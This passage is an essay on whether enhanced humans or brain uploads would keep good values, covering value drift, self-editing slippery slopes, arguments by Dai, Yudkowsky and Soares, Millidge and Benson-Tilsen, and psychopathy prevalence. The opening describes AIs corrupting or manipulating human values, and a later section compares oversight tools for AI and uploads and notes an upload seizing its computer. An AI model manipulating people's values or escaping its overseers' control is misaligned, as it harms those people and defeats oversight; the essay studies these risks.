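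Dai was originally concerned that AI could corrupt human values, either deliberately or by accident. In the accidental case, an AI that sincerely tries to help people corrupts their values anyway. It might give them power faster than they can develop morally, offer pleasures that some part of their motivation cannot resist, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. By trying to find out what people most like, it could in effect be searching for adversarial examples against their values.

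The other half is intentional. People could use their own AIs to manipulate everybody else's values, and Dai thinks attackers would have the advantage, because they can easily check whether a target now believes what they want, while a defender has the much harder task of distinguishing manipulation from useful information. Cutting off all outside contact would cut off the defender's own moral development. People with simple, fixed values would be safer, since they could tell their AIs to block any message that might change their minds. People who are unsure of their values and still want to learn could not do that.

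Most of the concerns about accidental value corruption apply to founders even without AI, because uploading and enhancement would themselves bring sudden power and new circumstances. An upload running a thousand times faster than a biological person would live through nearly three years every day, and no biological friend could keep up a conversation with it. An upload that tried out different edits to itself and kept whichever felt best would be searching for the weak points in its own values. Founders' values could also be corrupted deliberately, but that counts as malice, and an attacker with access to an upload's program might not even need persuasion.

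Founders might also lose the correction that other people provide. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that society would be worse at instilling values in extremely intelligent people, understanding what they were doing, and noticing when they were lying or mistaken. Someone who is always the cleverest person around might become overconfident about when breaking a norm is acceptable. If early enhanced people formed a close community, they might all make the same mistakes and fail to check one another.

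An AI safety researcher who replied to Dai thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it looks. Quick moral intuitions probably fail in strange conditions, but people can also reason explicitly, and explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one humans evolved in. Hunter-gatherers never lived among millions of strangers, for example, yet most city dwellers treat strangers tolerably. However, cities grew over many generations, which gave laws and customs time to adapt, while a founder might have to adjust to a much larger change within a few years.

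### Editing oneself by acceptable steps

An upload could also change its motives a little at a time. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander (2012) imagines that somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses it, even for $1 million, because he does not want people to die and knows that he would kill them. Then somebody offers him $1 million to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1%. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anybody and could save lives by giving the money to charity.

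The trouble starts when the offer is repeated. Gandhi might conclude, after careful thought, that he can safely take no more than five pills. But after five pills he is only 95% as reluctant as he was originally, and he does not mind going down to 90%. If each version of Gandhi is comfortable with a successor five percentage points less reluctant than himself, twenty rounds of five pills remove all of his reluctance and leave a man who would have horrified the original Gandhi.

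This is plainly corruption if we judge it by what the earlier Gandhi would have rejected. It may not be corruption if a legitimate process is what matters, since he made each choice freely and knew what the pill did. It counts as an accident if the original Gandhi meant to stop at five, because he did not intend to become a murderer.

Alexander thinks refusing even the first pill would be odd, since Gandhi would be turning down a million dollars to avoid a change that might never affect his behaviour. The better plan is to pick an arbitrary stopping point in advance and set a penalty for passing it. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. This works because the pills affect only his reluctance to kill, so he still wants his possessions. An upload that could change any of its motives could stop caring about the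 possessions before it passed the limit. It would need a limit it could not remove, probably one controlled by other people.

The story also requires someone to keep paying. In real life, the incentive might be comfort or success at work. The relief worker who reduced their distress in order to keep working could have a good reason to reduce it again after every bad year. Competition among copies, which also affects how much harm would follow, could create similar pressure.

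*Mahatma Armstrong* (Armstrong, 2013) tells another story with the same pattern but nothing sinister in it. A man who wants to be more altruistic extends his concern in stages to all sentient creatures, then to living things generally, and finally to things like rocks. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined showing this sequence to an AI as an example of what should not happen. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden one, and what general rule forbids it. In a continuation by a commenter called cousin_it, the human admits to not being clever enough to answer and asks the AI to make them a little cleverer. The AI then asks for the general rule that determines which upgrades are safe.

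This is a real difficulty for enhancement. People may need to be cleverer to know which changes to their minds are safe, and becoming cleverer is one of those changes. Commenters on Armstrong's story proposed several rules, and each has a cost:

- Let the first version of the person debate the last, and allow the change only if the first is convinced. Somebody then has to distinguish being convinced from being hypnotised or cleverly manipulated.
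- Forbid any change whose eventual consequences the present self would find objectionable. A committed racist would then stay racist for ever.
- Allow only two or three steps beyond the present self, and let the person revise the limit later. This permits some growth, but the person who revises the limit has already changed.

One commenter defended the later versions by comparing them to adults. Children might be appalled to learn that they will one day care more about work than play, and might look for a safe way to prevent it. Adults do not usually think children should have the final say. They can hold this view with some confidence because billions of people have grown up before and the results are familiar, but no one has yet seen the results of a long series of self-edits.

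### When reflection itself goes wrong

Careful thought is the obvious protection against all these changes. Dai has described moral and philosophical reflection as one of humans' built-in safety mechanisms. cousin_it disagreed, arguing that reflection is the unsafe part and basic instincts are the safety check. Someone's grand theory of society may imply that killing a whole class of people will bring a golden age, but their gut feeling is that so much killing is wrong.

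Dai replied with an example that instinct cannot settle, in which you discover that a game on your very powerful computer has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May you shut the game down? Does it help to save the creatures' data first, if you never intend to run the game again? What if two identical copies are running on the same computer, and you close only one? Leaving everything running also carries a risk, since it could use up resources that might have done more good elsewhere. Uploads would face these questions in practice. Our horror of killing developed among people who exist only once, and it is no clear guide to whether you may delete one of two identical copies a minute after they were made.

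Each of them seems to be right about a different kind of case, since instinct guards well against theories that recommend familiar crimes but is a poor guide to situations without precedent. Dai later suggested using intuition and explicit reasoning to check each other, so that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they already want, and sometimes people are so confident in one that they override the other. Dai gives Nazism and cults as possible examples of people exploiting such failures in others.

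Enhancement might upset the balance between argument and intuition. If it made people much better at constructing arguments but left their intuitions unchanged, they would more often follow their arguments over their intuitions, even when the arguments were bad. They would also notice more errors, so the net effect is hard to predict. It probably depends on whether they use the extra ability to test their conclusions or to defend them.

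Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has noticed that people who begin by distrusting what an AI would do with the universe after reflecting on its values tend to end up distrusting what humans would do after reflecting on theirs. Ordinary humanity also changes its values and reasons badly. If human reflection is unreliable in general, the long-run future is in some danger even if nobody is ever enhanced or uploaded. Only the additional change that enhancement and uploading cause should therefore count against them.

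### A simple model of drift

All five mechanisms move a person's values, but whether the movements add up depends on what happens afterwards. Let x be how far a founder's concern for strangers has moved from where it began, with zero meaning no change. A step might be a year of experience or a single self-edit. At each step,

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + random error

where the error averages zero and has variance s², so a typical error has size s. The number a is the fraction of the existing displacement that survives to the next step. If a is 1, nothing pulls the founder back. If a is 0.9, a tenth of the displacement disappears at every step, so there is a restoring force.

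Each step multiplies the variance of x by a² and then adds s². With a = 1, the variance grows by s² each step and reaches 100s² after 100 steps. With a = 0.9, it levels off at s²/(1 − a²), or about 5.3s², where each step removes as much variance as it adds. It is close to this level after 20 steps. The square root of the variance gives the typical distance from the starting point.

| Value of a | What happens to an existing displacement | Typical distance after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
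|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Shrinks by 10% a step | 2.3s | 2.3s |
| 0.99 | Shrinks by 1% a step | 6.6s | 7.1s |
| 1 | Stays as it is | 10s | 32s |
| 1.01 | Grows by 1% a step | 18s | About 148,000s |

The effect of a small difference in a starts small and becomes enormous over many steps. After 100 steps, the founder with a = 1.01 is not quite twice as far from the start as the founder with a = 1. After 1,000 steps, the gap is absurdly large and the model has surely stopped describing anything real, but the founder's original values would be long gone. Uploads could go through steps much faster than biological people, so they might reach the step counts in the right-hand column within a lifetime or even a few years.

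The Gandhi pill does not fit the model as it stands, because the pills always push in the same direction. Suppose each step adds a steady push of 0.1s to the random error, which a founder would hardly notice. With a = 1, the push moves the founder 10s in 100 steps, as far as the random errors typically do, and 100s in 1,000 steps, about three times as far as the random errors typically do. With a = 0.9, it never moves the founder more than 1s.

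An emulation fault, by contrast, arrives all at once. Suppose it displaces the upload by 10s. With a = 0.9, only about 1s would remain after 22 steps, so the upload would largely recover without help. But the fault might also damage whatever produces the pull, such as empathy or the capacity for shame. Then a would be 1 for that upload, and the displacement would stay. This is probably the worst kind of accident, because it changes the person's values and removes the means of correcting them.

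Real values have many dimensions, and the pull may be strong in some and missing in others. If nine of ten independent dimensions have a = 0.9 and one has a = 1, the dimension with no pull would account for about 95% of the total variance after 1,000 steps. A founder could, for example, remain honest, affectionate and hardworking but lose all concern for beings unlike themselves.

### Whether human values have a restoring force

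The disagreement about drift is therefore mostly about a. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, asks whether good human values have a broad basin of attraction. If they do, people who start with somewhat distorted values would tend to end up with good ones, as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. Dai asked this about humans working with AI, but the question applies equally to an upload who edits itself.

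The best argument for a basin is that careful thinking corrects itself. One commenter on Dai's question describes a thinker who looks for mistakes in their own reasoning, using their current best idea of what a mistake is. Broad principles of learning are harder to get wrong than a particular moral question, and experience shows which principles work. If the thinker starts out close enough, they might remove errors faster than they introduce new ones, which means that a is below 1 in the model. The commenter guesses that the basin is very thick in some dimensions and very thin in others, and that thinkers stay inside it only if they are appropriately careful.

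Another commenter observed that distorted values often rest on false beliefs, which contact with reality can correct. A racist who thinks that some people can barely suffer may change his mind after meeting them. But such contact would do nothing for an upload who already understood that others suffer and did not care.

*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, an essay from April 2026, makes the bolder claim that even most autocrats would choose a world full of flourishing people if they knew more, were wiser and had plenty of time to think. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what somebody would want under those conditions. The essay argues that autocrats have friends and a sense of beauty like everyone else, and that much of their cruelty comes from what they must do to stay in power. Commenters disagreed strongly. One replied that some people enjoy terrorising others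 for its own sake, and that a religious zealot's ideal world might include people burning in hell. The author granted that such people exist but thought they were rare.

If the essay is right, there is a strong pull towards decent values, and it works on malevolent people as well as on decent people who have drifted. But the argument depends on the mind being intact, and a bad scan might damage it. The argument also concerns what rulers would want after ideal reflection, with no threat to their position. A newly uploaded tyrant may fear rivals and have no wish to reflect. The pull would therefore make ordinary drift much less dangerous, but it would not protect anyone from faults that destroy it or from rulers who never reflect under those conditions.

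Dai is pessimistic because people also have bad preferences about how their own preferences should change. Many have no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, communities give status to people who sound certain, and powerful people often choose advisers who agree with them. All of these keep a person's values fixed, whether good or bad. The problem would be severe for a founder advised by loyal copies. Dai also thought it unlikely that humanity would be careful enough, and gave a deliberately high estimate of about three for the number of people then studying these questions in connection with AI.

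A pull could also lead somewhere bad. In the model, a founder always returns to zero, the place where they began, but reflection and culture might have several resting places. One commenter on Dai's question thought it would be astonishing if a society of humans and AIs, each influencing the other over generations, could settle in only one way. People might reach a terrible state through changes that each looked reasonable at the time. Armstrong suggested counting the resting places. If ten trillion different moral starting points led to only a thousand endpoints, where people ended up would depend more on how they reflected than on their original values. Armstrong took that as a sign of a flawed process, though another commenter replied that good methods for solving problems often have far fewer acceptable answers than starting points.

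The commenter who expected several resting places proposed a test from biology to tell acceptable endpoints from terrible ones. Under this test, a change has broken people if it would leave them unable to survive as hunter-gatherers, and others should then give less weight to what they say they want. The test would identify people who have wired their brains for constant pleasure, since they would not flee a predator. But a callous person who hunted well would pass, and it is unclear how to apply the test to an upload, which has no body to feed.

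A commenter on Dai's question argued that "true values" make no sense unless there is a basin, because a person's true values are the ones that careful reflection keeps arriving at. If the same person arrived at different values on different attempts, there would be no fact about which were corrupted. The commenter suggested studying this with moral reflection retreats, where researchers would survey people beforehand and compare where they ended up. Uploading would allow a much better experiment, in which researchers copied one consenting person many times, let the copies reflect separately for a subjective decade, and measured how far apart their values had moved. If the copies stayed close together, that would be good evidence of a restoring force in that person, although a shared scanning fault could make them agree on the wrong values.

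## The case that slow, modest enhancement keeps both risks manageable

Both dangers would probably be smaller if enhancement were slow and modest. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares defend such a plan in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect artificial superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. They want the world to stop that work and then try, among other things, to produce smarter researchers who might eventually build such an AI safely.

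### A step or two beyond the best scientists

Yudkowsky and Soares think present researchers are too easily fooled by their own theories, much as alchemists could not tell false confidence from real knowledge. In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but a mistake about superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it. They cite Einstein's work on general relativity as evidence that a person can sometimes reach the right answer from very little data. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising and stop believing in plans that would fail.

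The enhanced researchers would need only enough ability to solve the design problem, along with years or decades to work on it. They would not have to compete with a superintelligence. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call the attempt to keep up with AI doomed.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a major problem with the values of modestly enhanced people, because such people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everybody else and would not have to keep their minds intact while growing millions of times larger. The usual difficulty of getting a group to do its job instead of pursuing its own interests would remain, and it matters much more when the job is to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this tractable if the people start out visibly altruistic, gain intelligence only slowly,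 and work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. They accept that worrying about a power grab is reasonable, and they are very uncertain whether enhancement would work in practice.

Choosing altruistic people mainly guards against malice, going slowly mainly guards against accidents, and a good institution might help with both. Meeting all three conditions at once is hard. Nobody can check whether an embryo is altruistic, so a project using germline engineering would have to raise the children first and choose among them as adults, and those it turned down would keep their abilities. A project that enhanced adults could choose altruistic people beforehand, but altering their brains could damage the good values they already had.

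"Modest" is also a relative term. Benson-Tilsen has suggested aiming for about seven standard deviations above average, since some people have probably reached six. With existing polygenic scores, germline engineering might produce children who average 3.3. If their abilities were normally distributed around that average, about one in 25,000 would reach seven. Producing 20 such people would mean raising half a million children, far more than one institution could supervise. Better polygenic scores would reduce the number. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling for editing adult brains is a gain of two or three standard deviations, which could bring a volunteer who started at four or five up to seven. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan therefore seems to fit adult enhancement best, which is also where an accident could do more to change an existing person's values.

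### Yudkowsky's doubts in 2008

Yudkowsky used to be more sceptical. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he questioned whether enhancing people would be easier or safer than building AI. He argued that in the extreme case, uploading, scanning a brain, running it and then improving it would take more computing power, and probably more knowledge of how minds work, than building an AI from scratch. He compared this approach to making a Boeing 747 by enlarging a bird.

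Yudkowsky worried that enhancement might be unsafe because evolution did not build the brain to be modified. Its parts work together within narrow limits, and a change in the balance of a few chemicals can cause serious mental illness. He thought the danger of insanity would grow the further an enhanced person went beyond the natural range, and that an insane person much cleverer than anyone else would endanger the whole world. This is a fear of accidental corruption. He also asked, "How much damage can an evil augmented human do?" His first thought was that such a person might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. This second fear also covers malice, since the person might have been evil before the enhancement.

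The chapter presents a dilemma for modest enhancement. Raising an average person to an IQ of 140 might be fairly safe, but it would add little, because plenty of people already have that IQ. Raising a Nobel Prize winner beyond the human range would add something new, but would change the brain in ways nobody has tested. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were in effect betting that there is a range between these cases where people are clever enough to be useful and still close enough to normal to stay sane. That range may well exist, but there is no direct evidence about how wide it is.

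Yudkowsky's view of the alternative, self-improving AI, seems to have changed most. In 2008 he thought people could design an AI to improve itself stably, with safety margins that evolution never gave the brain, though he had no strong confidence that this would be easier or safer than enhancement. By 2025 he and Soares thought humanity was nowhere close to such a design. This makes enhancement look better by comparison, but it does not make enhanced people any safer than they looked in 2008.

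### What one body can do

Benson-Tilsen has a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on anyone's character. A biologically enhanced person still has one body and can follow only about one train of thought at a time, so they can't do very much without the help of many others. They also can't rewrite their own neurons by thinking about it, which rules out most of the self-editing that might lead an upload astray. Researchers could also increase the number of IQ-increasing variants or implanted connections gradually, watching how earlier recipients turned out.

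These limits would restrain a malevolent person and a person with damaged values equally. But they also applied to Hitler and Stalin, who each had one body and found many people to help them. A tyrant with these limits needs accomplices, but an upload that could copy itself might not. Benson-Tilsen accepts that his argument does not cover uploads, and says it may apply less to people whose brains are linked.

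Skull size may not be the exact limit. A commenter who had looked into the biology pointed out to Benson-Tilsen that infants' skulls stretch, and that genes active before birth determine how large the brain grows. The commenter also described experiments in which researchers made the neural stem cells of mice divide more times than usual. The mice grew bigger but badly disordered brains, and were unusually antisocial and aggressive. This change to the brain accidentally made behaviour worse, though it was a crude intervention in a very different species. Benson-Tilsen thinks going a little past the human range would be fairly safe, while an attempt to reach fifteen standard deviations might turn out more like the mice.

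### Millidge's case that humans are harder to align than AI

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, reached a much gloomier conclusion in a November 2025 essay. He considered a larger programme than Yudkowsky and Soares do. Laboratories would grow eggs and sperm from other cells, create millions or billions of embryos, edit and select them over several rounds, and bring the best to term in artificial wombs. Simple extrapolation suggests IQs in the 300s or higher, though Millidge warns that this may fail so far outside the normal range.

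Millidge guesses that each person would cost about $100,000, roughly the present price of IVF with a surrogate mother. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on this, about what it spends on data centres, it could produce 10 million enhanced people a year, roughly as many as are born in China. Most of the technology is far from ready. Scientists have produced eggs and sperm this way in mice but not in humans, and Millidge knew of no animal that an artificial womb had supported from fertilisation to birth. He expects wide use to be 15 to 30 years away. The children would then need at least 20 years to grow up, so any large effect on the world is some 40 to 50 years away.

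Millidge argues that alignment, the problem of making sure that a powerful mind has acceptable values, is worse for these people than for AI. Researchers worry that AI systems might turn out to be selfish or deceptive, but we already know that humans can be. People want power, pleasure and status for themselves. Clever sociopaths can carry out elaborate betrayals and behave well until it suits them to stop. Great wealth or power also tends to corrupt people over time. The sociopaths are an example of malice, and corruption by power is an example of accidental value corruption. Ordinary selfishness is neither, because it is there from the start and need not involve any wish to harm or dominate.

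Millidge adds that people have much less control over a biological mind than over an AI. Engineers choose an AI's training data, but children find their own sources of information and often reject what adults try to teach them. Engineers can also test a change to an AI quickly, while testing how a set of genes affects character takes about 20 years because the child has to grow up first. Benson-Tilsen hopes that researchers could learn which gene variants lead to sociopathy and cautiously select against them. If they waited for each generation to reach adulthood before taking the next step, five steps would take a century. The genetic data would also be weakest at the extremes, where there are very few people to study.

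Success with one enhanced person also does not carry over to the next. A company can align one AI and copy it, but each enhanced person would grow up differently, even with the same genes. Millidge asks what anyone would do if 10% of a generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. Few people object to retraining a faulty AI, but the equivalents for humans are execution, permanent imprisonment or brainwashing.

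Most of the points about control do not apply to uploads, or apply only in part.

| What engineers can do with an AI, according to Millidge | With an enhanced biological person | With an upload |
|---|---|---|
| Understand its basic design and how it learns | Hardly at all | Only partly, since a copy might run before anyone understood it well |
| Record its thoughts without its noticing | No, because brain scanners are crude and obvious | Yes, but somebody still has to work out what the records mean |
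| Decide everything it experiences | No | Yes, as long as somebody else controls its computer |
| Pause it, or go back to an earlier version | No | Yes |
| Change one particular motive | Only very roughly | Possibly, if they know which connections to change |
| Copy an individual who turned out well | No, since clones would still develop differently | Yes |

Millidge himself notes that neuroscience good enough to give people this sort of control over a brain would more or less amount to uploading. An upload would escape the bodily limits that reassure Benson-Tilsen, but it would also lose most of the privacy and permanence that worry Millidge. Whether this makes uploads safer depends on who controls the computer. A careful project could use its access to find and reverse an accidental change, but a malevolent operator could use it to make an upload obedient. A malevolent upload that gained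 control of its own computer could lock everyone else out.

Millidge's points about human nature apply to uploads in full, since a faithful copy keeps the original person's character.

One proposal for uploads, similar to the plan of Yudkowsky and Soares, is to scan many people with a range of values and temperaments, then enhance them all slowly without letting any get far ahead. When a participant in an online discussion suggested this, another replied that the uploads would soon be cleverer than the people in charge of them, especially if they obtained enough computing power to run much faster, and that they could cause a disaster out of curiosity without being hostile. Enhancement is harder to keep slow in uploads because somebody can speed up the program, whereas a biological brain takes 20 years to grow.

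### Whether a slightly changed human keeps good values

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, written in answer to Millidge, argues for enhancing people over at least the next hundred years instead of building AI that is smarter than humans. It assumes that a being's values depend fairly smoothly on how it is made. If people growing up in present societies have pretty good values, then slightly different people growing up in slightly different societies should too. Someone who takes a course in linear algebra, or has gene therapy that changes one variant affecting learning, is still much the same person, whereas a mind trained from scratch might be nothing like them.

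This is plausible for most small changes, but a change can be small in one respect and large in another. Yudkowsky gives the example of brain chemistry, where a slight adjustment can have drastic effects. A fault that weakened only empathy might also leave nearly all of the brain unchanged. The argument is therefore more convincing for gene variants that many healthy people already carry than for new implants or brain emulation.

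*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* also predicts that power would be less concentrated than with AI. Enhanced children would grow up in different families, schools and countries, and no single laboratory would control them. They would need the same air and food as everybody else, so they would have less reason than an AI to make the planet unlivable. Because the changes would come slowly, governments would have more time to think about each one. These are good reasons to expect less lock-in, whether the danger comes from malevolent people or from accidents. They are less reassuring about a programme as large as the one Millidge describes, since a state that paid for 10 million children a year might also want to decide how they were brought up.

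A commenter under that essay disagreed with Millidge about how many bad people a society can tolerate. The commenter thought it would be fine if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the other 99% could deal with them, but that 10% was a bit high. At Millidge's rate of production, 1% would mean 100,000 new psychopaths a year. Ordinary societies survive having a minority of psychopaths partly because one person can rarely kill millions, and strong enhancement might change that.

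The same commenter would happily hand the future to about ten clones of themselves, with health and intelligence raised by two to four standard deviations. Each clone could receive different gene edits, so that no single error affected all of them. This is a sensible precaution against accidental corruption, but it would not protect against malevolence, because all ten clones might inherit any cruel streak in the original person.

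Millidge thinks people get their moral ideas mostly from culture and language, and he doesn't believe humans are uniquely suited to having good values. In his view, moral ideas have changed so much that most past societies would see the present as a decline, and he expects the values of enhanced people to keep drifting in the same way. Not all of that drift would be corruption, but it is a reason to doubt that a human brain is enough to keep values stable.

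Much of this dispute is about whether enhanced humans would be better than AI. The reply to Millidge says that it would be very bad if enhanced people killed everybody else, but that the future would still be a human one, and that this is important. Somebody could accept every argument for preferring enhanced people to AI and still think enhanced people were likely to do terrible things.

### Who would use enhancement

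Yudkowsky and Soares would enhance altruistic people first. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen instead assumes that enhancement will be open to everyone, because he considers it largely infeasible, and ethically fraught, to restrict it to the morally good. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he presents wide access as a safeguard. Societies usually rely on a majority to restrain people who break their moral rules, and a technology that strengthens everybody strengthens that majority too. If only a few people had access, rule-breakers might capture the technology, which would be a form of malice, or the people who had it might start to break the rules, which could be accidental corruption by power.

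Benson-Tilsen's other argument for wide access starts from the premise that it is easier to do great harm than great good. Persson and Savulescu use the same premise to argue against cognitive enhancement, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. A surgeon needs far more knowledge to heal a patient than to injure one, so good outcomes depend more on difficult ideas, and extra intelligence should give the most help to people trying to do good.

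An example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose that causing a catastrophe takes an IQ of 145 and devising a defence takes 175. In a population of a billion people with an average IQ of 100, about 1.35 million could cause the catastrophe and fewer than 300 could devise the defence. If everyone's IQ rose by 15 points, the number who could devise the defence would grow about 110 times, to nearly 32,000, while the number who could cause the catastrophe would grow only about 17 times, to 23 million. This supports Benson-Tilsen. But if one person in 100,000 would cause a catastrophe given the chance, the number both willing and able would rise from about 13 to about 228, which supports Persson and Savulescu. The outcome depends on whether the defenders finish their work before one of the 228 succeeds. Until the defence is ready, even modest enhancement could be dangerous if it reached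 everybody at once.

Benson-Tilsen wrote the list of dangers in *HIA and X-risk part 2* as an attempt to doubt his own project. He thinks many of the arguments are false or misleading as stated, though some give him pause.

The worry closest to malice is that early adopters may be unusually reckless, selfish or overconfident, since they go ahead despite the reasons to be cautious about enhancement. Some parents might want gifted children to serve a cause, and governments that force people to accept enhancement might force them to do other things. A group of enhanced people could therefore have worse characters than average even if the procedure changed nobody's character. A procedure that attracts unscrupulous people will probably attract some malevolent ones, though reckless people are not necessarily malevolent. In the discussion of the reply to Millidge, a commenter raised the related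 danger that parents or a state choosing genes for personality might select for obedience.

Other items on the list concern accidental corruption. If enhancement became controversial, enhanced people might suffer persecution and become antisocial or nihilistic in response. Unenhanced people might also stop caring about the future if they came to believe they had no influence over it. Testing enhanced people would not reveal this second kind of corruption, because it would occur only in people without enhancement.

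Weaker social control would make both dangers worse. It could leave decent people uncorrected, and Benson-Tilsen suggests that institutions might have trouble punishing extremely clever people, which would help malevolent ones escape justice. Modest enhancement would limit this problem, since teachers, police and colleagues already deal with people somewhat cleverer than themselves.

Some of the most serious worries apply even without malice or corruption. A person whose motives stayed decent could still do great damage if their wisdom lagged behind their ability. Benson-Tilsen is especially concerned about AI research. Extra intelligence would help most where progress depends on difficult ideas, and he thinks AI research depends on them more than lawmaking does. Lawmaking also takes time, persuasion and political attention, which cleverer people cannot supply nearly as fast as ideas. So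 researchers could get further ahead of the people trying to regulate them, even if every researcher meant well.

### Intelligence and strategic competence

In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Wei Dai questioned whether more intelligence would help with humanity's largest problems. Dai estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145. Almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, were not trying to do anything about the danger from AI. Ten years earlier, the explanation could have been that they had never thought about it, but that had become much less plausible. Dai concluded that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement might create more and harder strategic problems without producing people who can handle them.

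Another commenter objected that 11 million was too high because it assumed that the average IQ worldwide is 100. Dai's recalculations gave between one million and 7.5 million, which is still a large number. A better objection is that many of these people may have considered the danger and disagreed about it, or cared more about something else. Their absence from AI risk work is strong evidence of incompetence only if a competent person would clearly choose that work. Dai has elsewhere described enhancement, together with a pause in AI development, as the best bet.

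A reply to Dai suggested that strategic competence requires high intelligence combined with other traits that nobody has yet identified. More intelligence would help people with those traits achieve much more, but people without them could use it as a substitute only with a lot of effort. Suppose 7.5 million people have the necessary intelligence and one in 10,000 of them also has the other traits, making 750 strategically competent people. If enhancement multiplied the number of highly intelligent people by ten, there would be 7,500 competent ones, which could matter a great deal for a problem that a few thousand people can solve. But there would also be nearly 75 million others clever enough to create new problems, and the proportion of highly intelligent people who are competent would be no higher than before.

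Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that they never expected much from people with an IQ of 145. They expect people to become able to recognise their own errors reliably only beyond Einstein's level. Dai's evidence cannot rule that out, since it comes from the existing range of ability. A commenter under the reply to Millidge recalled a study in which cleverer people were better at defending false beliefs, which would have counted against the plan, but later withdrew the point because the finding had not replicated. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen answers such doubts by arguing that wisdom and good judgement are themselves difficult mental tasks, so people with more brainpower should be better able to acquire them. That would be easier to believe if there were a good way to measure wisdom in clever people alive today.

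## How often each would occur: evidence from people today

No strongly enhanced people or uploads exist, so any estimate of how often either danger would arise has to start from ordinary people. The evidence on malevolence is more direct, because founders would come from the existing population and psychologists have measured how common dark traits are in it. The closest evidence on accidental value corruption comes from the side effects of treatments given to people who were already ill, and those treatments were hardly ever meant to increase intelligence.

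### How common psychopathy is

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies with a total of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics. It estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 7.9%). Estimates from individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%.

Part of that spread comes from how psychopathy is defined. The strictest common method is the revised Psychopathy Checklist, in which a rater interviews the person, consults records and scores 20 items, usually with a threshold of 30 out of 40. Studies that used the checklist or its short version gave a combined rate of 1.2%, while studies that used other methods, mostly questionnaires, gave 5.4%. Both estimates are imprecise, and the difference between methods fell just short of statistical significance once Sanz-García and colleagues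 adjusted for the kind of people in each sample.

Neither figure is quite the one we want. The checklist was developed through research on prisoners and gives points for juvenile delinquency and breaking parole, so it can miss a callous person who has never been caught. Clinics can miss such people too because, as Althaus and Baumann point out, anyone with good self-control and no obvious problems has little reason to see a therapist. Questionnaires can instead count people who are not callous. One of the pooled studies counted anybody who scored at least one and a half standard deviations above average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of any population will score that high, even if everyone in it is kind.

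Psychopathy is only one of the four traits in the Dark Tetrad. *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* cites earlier work in which sadism was the only one of the four that independently predicted whether people would make an effort to hurt an innocent person. A count of psychopaths therefore includes some people who are callous but not cruel, and misses some sadists. About 1% seems a fair guess for severe cases, and 4% or 5% for a looser definition, but the true rate of dangerous malevolence could be outside that range.

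### Whether leaders have more of it

Founders will not be a random sample. In the same meta-analysis, the rate of psychopathy was 12.9% among people recruited through organisations and 1.9% in the general community. The higher figure is weak evidence that psychopaths do well at work, because it comes from three studies with 668 people in total and its confidence interval runs from 3.2% to 24.7%. One study sampled American managers and executives, another Australian purchasing staff, and the third an advertising agency where nearly half the participants were junior employees. The rate was also above the community figure among university students, at 8.1%, though few of them hold leadership positions.

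Larger reviews have found much weaker tendencies. In a summary of their 2019 meta-analysis for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Karen Landay and P. D. Harms report that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become business leaders and slightly less effective once they did. The first result held for men. The link also depends on how researchers measure leadership. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* cites a meta-analysis, apparently the same one, in which psychopathy was associated with the number of leadership positions someone had held, but not with whether colleagues regarded them as an informal leader. Narcissism is more clearly linked to becoming a leader. The meta-analysis *Narcissism and Leadership* found that narcissists more often become leaders, apparently because they are extraverted, but are no better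 at leading.

A weak correlation can still matter when selection is strict. Suppose 1% of the population are psychopaths, and psychopathy has a correlation of only 0.1 with whatever gets people chosen as founders. About 2% of founders would be psychopaths if projects took the top 1% of candidates, and a little over 3% if they took the top one in a million. Choosing founders by lottery would keep the rate at 1%.

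These studies are about companies, and *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?* (2026) points out that most research on dark traits at work relies on one-off surveys in which people describe themselves. A clever and manipulative person has good reason to lie in such a survey. No comparable studies exist of people who volunteer to have their brains scanned and destroyed. The procedure might attract the terminally ill, the adventurous or people who want to live for ever, and nobody knows how malevolent those groups are.

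### How far dark traits are inherited

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in a trait, genes probably explain some of the differences between people in that trait. The share that genes explain is called heritability. *Narcissism Runs in Families due to Genetics*, by Mitja Back and colleagues, applied an extended version of this method to 6,715 German twins, siblings, parents and partners. *Narcissism runs in the family, but not because of parenting* (Petrova, 2026) reports that genes accounted for about half of the differences in narcissism. The rest came from experiences that siblings do not share, and growing up in the same home made almost no difference.

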